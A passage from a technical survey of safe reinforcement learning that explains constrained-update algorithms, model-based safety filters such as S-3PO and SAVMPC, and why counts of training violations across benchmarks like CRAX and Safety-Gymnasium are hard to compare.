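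At each iteration, the agent runs its current policy for N episodes. It estimates the expected cost and how both reward and cost would change with the parameters θ. Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus the limit, so a safe policy has V(θ) ≤ 0. The algorithm looks for new parameters y that improve the reward and satisfy

αh V(θ) + ∇V(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖² / (2h) ≤ 0

The gradient term predicts the change in cost, and the squared term allows for the error in that prediction. The constants α and h control how much of the remaining safety margin an update can use. If the current cost is 5 below the limit and αh is 0.1, the new cost is at least 4.5 below it, provided the estimates are exact and h is small enough given how sharply the cost can change.

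The estimates are never exact, and making them accurate enough takes many episodes. If each step costs at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and an episode lasts 100 steps, the paper's bound requires about 24,000 episodes to estimate the expected cost to within 1 with 95% confidence. The gradient estimate must also be accurate, and the number of episodes it requires grows with the number of policy parameters. The agent needs new episodes for every update.

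The guarantee also applies to each update separately. If every update is safe with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 updates are all safe is 37%. A designer can require a higher probability, but this takes even more episodes.

Mestres and colleagues prove that the policy approaches a neighbourhood of a point where small changes can't improve the reward without breaking the constraint. That point may not be the best safe policy overall. They also assume that the policy gives every action a probability above zero, so the agent can make a fatal action rare but can't rule it out. This guarantee, too, is therefore only about average cost.

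### Knowing what the cost depends on

A designer without a safe policy may know enough about the environment for an algorithm to calculate one. C-UCRL, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues cite, requires all the transition probabilities and learns only the rewards and costs. With high probability it never violates the constraints, but its regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(1/2).

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) requires the designer to know less, because many details of a task don't affect its cost. A delivery robot's battery use, for example, may depend on its route and load but not on which customer is waiting. The designer only has to identify the variables that affect cost and know how they change. The algorithm then merges states with the same values for those variables, which preserves the expected cost.

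In one test problem, an agent moves between three states with different rewards, but every move costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. The three states are therefore equivalent in terms of cost, and the cost of any plan is the number of moves. The agent can compute this before its first episode.

The algorithm uses the merged model to calculate what Simão and colleagues call the abstract policy. If the designer's knowledge is correct, this policy's expected cost is guaranteed to stay within the limit, but it may earn less reward because it ignores differences that affect only reward. A second policy, the ground policy, uses the full state and can become optimal, but its cost is uncertain because the agent still has to learn how the other variables behave.

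One version of the algorithm therefore calculates the highest expected cost the ground policy could have under any model consistent with the data. If the limit is 3 and this cost is 3.4, the agent runs the abstract policy. When additional data reduce this cost to 2.9, the agent switches to the ground policy. The switch is safe if the true model is among those considered, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

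Bura and colleagues list AlwaysSafe's regret as unknown, and in their test the regret didn't reach square-root growth within the episodes they ran. In the original AlwaysSafe experiments, Simão and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, so the proof covers the abstract policy in those experiments but not the switch to the ground policy.

In another of their problems, the agent walks past a cliff and incurs a higher cost the closer it is to the edge, with a limit of 2 on the expected cost. The best policy picks one of two routes at random, each half the time, which gives an average cost of exactly 2. One of the routes must cost more than 2, so the agent exceeds 2 in half its episodes, yet the policy counts as perfectly safe because the limit applies only to the average.

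### Checking every action against a model

Ruling out collisions at every step takes stronger assumptions. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents S-3PO, an algorithm that has access during training to a model of the robot that returns the next state for any action. The model can be a simulator whose inner workings are unknown.

The method rates each state with a safety index φ, which depends on how close the robot is to an obstacle and how quickly it is approaching. An action a in state s passes the safety check if

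φ(next state) ≤ max( φ(s) − η, 0 )

where η is a positive constant. A robot with φ at or below 0 therefore stays there, and one above 0 has to reduce it. If the proposed action doesn't pass, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does. Because the filter doesn't have to learn anything, it works from the first step.

The model also provides information that an agent with a filter normally lacks. If the proposed action would have led to φ = 0.4 and the replacement leads to φ = −0.1, the agent receives an "imaginary cost" of 0.5. From this, it can learn how dangerous the action was without taking it, and learn to avoid such actions even after the filter is removed.

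The guarantee of zero violations assumes that the robot's motion has no randomness and that the model predicts it perfectly. It also assumes that the robot can always accelerate and turn as the filter requires, that the time between steps is close to zero, and that at most one obstacle can be dangerous at a time. The last assumption excludes narrow gaps where steering away from one pillar brings the robot closer to another.

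Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on simulated robots that must reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars, mostly for 6 million steps per task. S-3PO had no training violations in the results they highlight, and its reward was comparable to that of other constrained methods. The filter intervened less and less often, until it was hardly needed.

The count of zero covers only the steps with the filter on. After each of the 200 rounds of training, Sun and colleagues also ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter, or 2 million in total. The cost in these tests fell to nearly zero as training went on, but the early policies violated the constraint. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would count as training violations too.

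## Measuring and comparing violations during training

Sun and colleagues could report zero training violations for S-3PO because they counted only the steps taken with the filter on. Other studies count differently, and the choice of what to count can change which of two methods looks safer.

### Four measures and two robots

Suppose two robots learn to run under a speed limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, every step above the speed limit is unsafe, and the cost limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode.

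Robot A trains for 1,000 episodes and has 24 unsafe steps in each, always in one unbroken run. Robot B trains for 2,000 episodes. It has 110 unsafe steps in each of the first 200 episodes, in runs of up to 10, and then 5 isolated ones in each later episode. Both finished policies meet the limit. Lower is better for every measure in the table:

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
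| Total unsafe steps | 24,000 | 31,000 | A |
| Unsafe steps per training step | 0.0240 | 0.0155 | B |
| Average overshoot, as a fraction of the cost limit | 0 | 0.34 | A |
| Longest unsafe run, as a fraction of the episode | 0.0240 | 0.0019 | B |

The total number of violations is the natural measure if every unsafe step does the same damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds up violations of safety specifications over the whole run, so a step that violates two specifications presumably counts twice. Because a total can only grow, it puts methods that train longer at a disadvantage.

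The cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, has the opposite bias, because a long safe period at the end dilutes the violations at the start. After its first 1,000 episodes, Robot B had a cost rate of 0.026, higher than Robot A's, and its rate fell below Robot A's only because it kept training.

The third measure comes from CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues. With a cost limit d, it is

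average over training of max( 0, cost per episode − d ) / d

A value of 0.5 means the excess over the limit, averaged over all of training, was half the limit. Episodes below the limit can't offset those above it, but Robot A's 24,000 unsafe steps add nothing to this value.

In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) object to positive cost limits, such as 25, where any cost means a catastrophic failure. They argue that such a limit mixes up the safety requirement with an algorithm setting, and they set the limit to 0. With a limit of 0, CRAX's measure would divide by zero, so a study that uses this limit has to report something else.

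### Long runs of unsafe steps

The last row of the table is a simple form of expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* introduced. For each episode, the longest run of unsafe steps is divided by the episode's length. EMCC is the highest of these values in each batch of episodes collected between updates, averaged over the batches. The paper calculates it separately for each third of training. The reasoning is that a long stay in a forbidden zone does more harm than briefly crossing its edge and teaches the agent less about where the edge is.

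The paper compares five algorithms, with three seeds each. In one of its tasks, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Constrained Policy Optimization and WCSAC had the same cost rate on this task, 0.11, but in the last third of training EMCC was 0.20 for Constrained Policy Optimization and 0.50 for WCSAC. WCSAC's unsafe steps therefore came in much longer stretches of consecutive steps.

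EMCC can also make an unsafe policy look good. In an easier version of the task, a Lagrangian method called TRPO-Lag learned to go straight through the zone, which took 9 steps of a 50-step episode, although the cost limit was 5. This gave it an EMCC of 0.18, the lowest of the five. The paper recommends reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows such a policy immediately.

A less obvious problem is that EMCC depends on the batch size, even when algorithms behave identically. Suppose one episode in twenty has an unsafe run that lasts half the episode, and the others have none. If EMCC averages only the worst tenth of the batches, as it does in some of the paper's results, its value is 0.5 for an algorithm that collects 20 episodes per batch but 0.25 for one that collects a single episode per batch.

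This affects a comparison on a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, where TRPO-Lag collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lag collected one. SAC-Lag had almost twice the cost rate, 0.33 against 0.17, but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training, 0.21 against 0.58. The paper concludes that SAC-Lag explored more safely. Some of that difference may come from the batch size. SAC-Lag's final policy also had an average cost of 182, well above the limit of 25.

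Mestres and colleagues measure violations by policy instead of by step, reporting the percentage of policies during training that satisfy the constraint. In their simulations, less than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies violated it with only 10 episodes per update, and none did with 400. The theory behind the algorithm requires many thousands of episodes per update, which seems very cautious for this task.

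*CSPO* (2026) reports how often an algorithm exceeds the limit and how long it takes to get back below it. Both numbers are needed to compare algorithms. An algorithm that exceeds the limit once, for 10 rounds of training, has an average recovery time of 10 rounds. One that exceeds it 20 times, for 2 rounds each, has an average recovery time of 2 rounds but spends four times as many rounds above the limit.

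### A speed limit for a humanoid robot

CRAX runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher. This allowed Tomilin and colleagues to train each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

Overshoot during training was measured for four constrained algorithms at the easiest level. PPOLag is a Lagrangian method, and PPOPID is the version that uses Stooke and colleagues' controller. P3O increases a cost penalty while the agent is above the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can change the policy.

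On Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding 1.41 metres per second. Three of the four algorithms exceeded the cost limit of 25 during training, though all four met it at the end. Two other constrained algorithms in the benchmark, CRPO and PPOSauté, were still above the limit when training stopped:

| Algorithm | Above the limit during training | Final cost | Final reward |
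|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | Yes | 1,153.0 | 5,376 |
| PPOLag | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPOPID | Yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | Yes | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3.1 | 228 |
| CRPO | Yes, including at the end | 29.0 | 2,824 |
| PPOSauté | Yes, including at the end | 480.5 | 2,867 |

FOCOPS is the exception, but judging by its reward, the robot barely learned to move forward. A robot that hardly moves, or soon falls over, has little chance to break a speed limit. A comparison of safety during training therefore also needs a measure of learning, such as reward.

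P3O learned fastest on average over the eight tasks. It also had the largest overshoot on every task but one, and on Humanoid Velocity its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. PPOPID overshot less than PPOLag wherever either exceeded the limit, which is what its controller is meant to achieve. Their final costs and rewards on Humanoid Velocity were similar, so a table of final results would not show this difference.

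On two other tasks, none of the four algorithms ever exceeded the limit. The final policy of ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, did not exceed it either, so the limit was too loose to test how well the algorithms control costs.

Averaging over 500 million steps can also hide a burst of early violations. Suppose the humanoid has 250 unsafe steps per episode for the first 1% of training and then stays within the limit. Its average overshoot is only 0.09, even though that first 1% contains 2,500 episodes of 2,000 steps each, with 625,000 unsafe steps in total.

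These results compare different ways of penalizing or limiting cost in the policy update. None of the algorithms has a conservative critic, an action filter or a recovery policy, so CRAX can't show which of those remedies prevents the most early violations.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) tests a filter called SAVMPC that needs no cost critic and no list of forbidden states. Before the agent acts, SAVMPC uses a simulator to predict which state the action would lead to. A planner then samples sequences of actions in the simulator and looks for one that leads back to the agent's current state.

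If the planner finds a way back to a safe state, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the policy proposes another one, and after a fixed number of rejections the filter ends the episode. If unsafe states are impossible to leave, any state with a way back to a safe one must be safe, so an agent that starts in a safe state and checks every step stays safe.

Pflueger and Everett tested the filter on two simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. In one, a vehicle has to reach a goal on the other side of a sinkhole. In the other, a cart balances a pole and earns more reward the further the pole leans, up to a limit of 12 degrees. A violation ends the episode. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation and the final reward:

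| Method | Navigation: violations / reward | Cart and pole: violations / reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.6% / 959 | 77.3% / 542 |
| Learned reversibility check | 4.0% / 968 | 35.1% / 539 |
| Leave No Trace | 6.1% / 376 | 58.5% / 120 |
| PPO with a perfect safety oracle | 0% / 782 | 0% / 538 |
| PPO with SAVMPC | 0% / 843 | 0% / 534 |

The oracle is a filter with access to the true constraint. SAVMPC matched its zero violations without that access, at a similar reward. The learned check also rejects actions that seem irreversible, but it has to learn from experience which ones are. As with a cost critic, the agent commits violations during that learning.

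Leave No Trace had a higher violation rate than plain PPO on the navigation task, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Leave No Trace also uses a different learning algorithm, SAC, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its reset policy.

SAVMPC's zeros depend on strong assumptions:

- The simulator can return the next state for any action, and the real system behaves the same way, without randomness.
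- The agent starts in a state known to be safe.
- No sequence of actions leads out of an unsafe state.

The last assumption excludes many constraints in this field. A humanoid that breaks a speed limit can slow down again, and a car that enters a hazard zone can drive out. SAVMPC would allow both actions because the agent can undo them. It would also block harmless actions that the agent can't undo, such as stepping off a low kerb that the robot can't climb.

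The planner also accepts a path that ends within a set tolerance of the current state. Pflueger and Everett tested two tolerances on 300,000 random ten-step trajectories in a space with fifteen obstacles. SAVMPC disagreed with the true constraint 264,064 times with the tighter tolerance and 27,974 times with the looser one. In every disagreement, it rejected a safe state. Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes SAVMPC more likely to accept an unsafe state, although this didn't happen in the test.

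### Comparisons under one protocol

The fairest way to compare the remedies is to run them on the same tasks with the same definition of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes this comparison for SQRL, Recovery RL and two methods that penalize predicted risk. It leaves out conservative safety critics because their code was not available.

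Their own algorithm, SMBPO, learns a model of the environment and trains the policy partly on short predicted trajectories. The designer supplies a rule that identifies violations, so the algorithm can recognize a fall in a prediction before the robot has that fall. A predicted violation earns a reward of −C at every step from then on. If a violation follows within H steps of the point where it becomes unavoidable, the penalty is large enough when

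C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed only about 0.11. An unsafe action can earn at most ten more good steps, which are worth about 9.6 in total, and the endless penalty cancels them. The guarantee also needs a model whose range of predictions always includes the true next state, which a newly trained model can't promise.

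Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with other safety methods on four simulated running robots, with five seeds each. An episode ended when the robot fell or, for one of the robots, when its head touched the ground. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the other methods with far fewer violations. The paper plots return against total violations but gives no table of counts.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, compared Recovery RL and SMBPO with two other methods on the same four robots, in three runs of a million steps each. The first, CPQ, stops the policy from learning from actions with a high predicted cost. The second, their own SSkP, learns from demonstrations to predict whether a ten-step sequence of actions will end in a violation, then searches for a sequence with low predicted risk.

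They also plot return against total violations. Their table reports the average reward per step divided by the number of violations, multiplied by 1,000, so higher is better:

| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | SMBPO | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 28.68 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 147.00 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 5.74 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

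SMBPO has the best ratio on Ant, although Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy there. It must have had few violations relative to the little reward it earned. CPQ also ended with fewer violations than the other methods because it learned so little. This ratio, like the one Thananjeyan and colleagues used for Recovery RL, doesn't measure how many violations a method prevents.

SMBPO's large advantage over Recovery RL in the earlier study mostly disappears here. Their ratios are nearly equal on Cheetah and Humanoid, and Recovery RL is ahead on Hopper. One possible reason is that Zhang and Guo pretrained Recovery RL on demonstration data, which SMBPO doesn't use. The different measure and the small number of runs (three) may also contribute.

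*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) includes conservative safety critics in a comparison. Its method, ADVICE, lets the agent act without protection for the first 500 to 1,000 episodes and records which actions led directly to failure or success. A neural network then learns to place similar actions close together. ADVICE blocks a new action if too few of its nearest neighbours are safe, and it becomes stricter when violations increase.

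Bethell and colleagues report that their filter, ADVICE, led to about 50% fewer violations than earlier approaches, including a Lagrangian method and a filter that stores unsafe actions in a table. But ADVICE can't prevent violations while it collects its first data, which takes 500 to 1,000 episodes. If 40% of those episodes end in a failure, the agent fails 200 to 400 times before the filter exists.

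None of these comparisons includes conservative critics, SQRL and Recovery RL together. Combining numbers from separate papers may not be a reliable way to fill this gap.

### Why counts from different papers can't be ranked

Papers count violations differently. If a car spends 24 steps of an episode inside traps, Bharadhwaj and colleagues would count no failure, because their mazes allow 24 such steps. A study that adds up unsafe steps would count 24 violations, and one with a cost limit of 25 per episode would count none.

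Comparisons also depend on whether a violation ends the episode. Suppose two robots fall in every episode, one after 100 steps and the other after 1,000. Both have a failure rate of 100% per episode, but in a million steps the first falls 10,000 times and the second 1,000 times. If episodes end early for other reasons, the average cost per episode can be misleadingly low. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* found that TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode early in training than another method, but also much shorter episodes.

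Studies also train agents for different numbers of steps. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) compares its own agents' total training violations with those of Constrained Policy Optimization, which trained for two to five times as many steps. Some of the reported reduction must come from the shorter training. Dividing by the number of steps would not fully correct this, since violations are usually more frequent at the start.

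Designers often choose settings on the same task they use for testing. Thomas and colleagues considered three risk thresholds and three discount factors for each robot. They picked the values that suited Recovery RL and then used them for SQRL and the other critic-based methods, which may favour Recovery RL. With the chosen values, even a perfect critic would flag an inevitable fall only one to three steps ahead.

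Tuning also causes violations that the final count omits. If a robot falls 300 times per run and the designer tries all nine combinations once, it falls 2,700 times before the reported experiment begins. These falls do no harm in a simulator, but a designer with a physical robot would have to use settings chosen elsewhere, and the published count may then be too low for that robot.

Settings unrelated to safety can change a ranking too. On Point Push, where the agent pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on how much PPO changes its action probabilities in one update. The rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS, while the three methods' costs hardly changed.

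Most studies use too few seeds to detect moderate differences. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval was the mean plus or minus about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, a method with an average of 100 violations could have a true mean anywhere from 60 to 140. Their figures cover final reward and cost, and counts of rare failures may vary even more. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 and did not show that the result was unreliable.

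Finally, a count of violations usually starts when the agent begins its main task. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave out the violations in their pretraining data, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave out falls during pretraining when they report fall rates. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports zero unsafe training steps for several methods, compared with about 50,000 for an agent that learned in the real environment. The zero is correct for policy training, which took place entirely inside a learned simulator, but it excludes any unsafe steps that occurred while collecting the simulator's training data.
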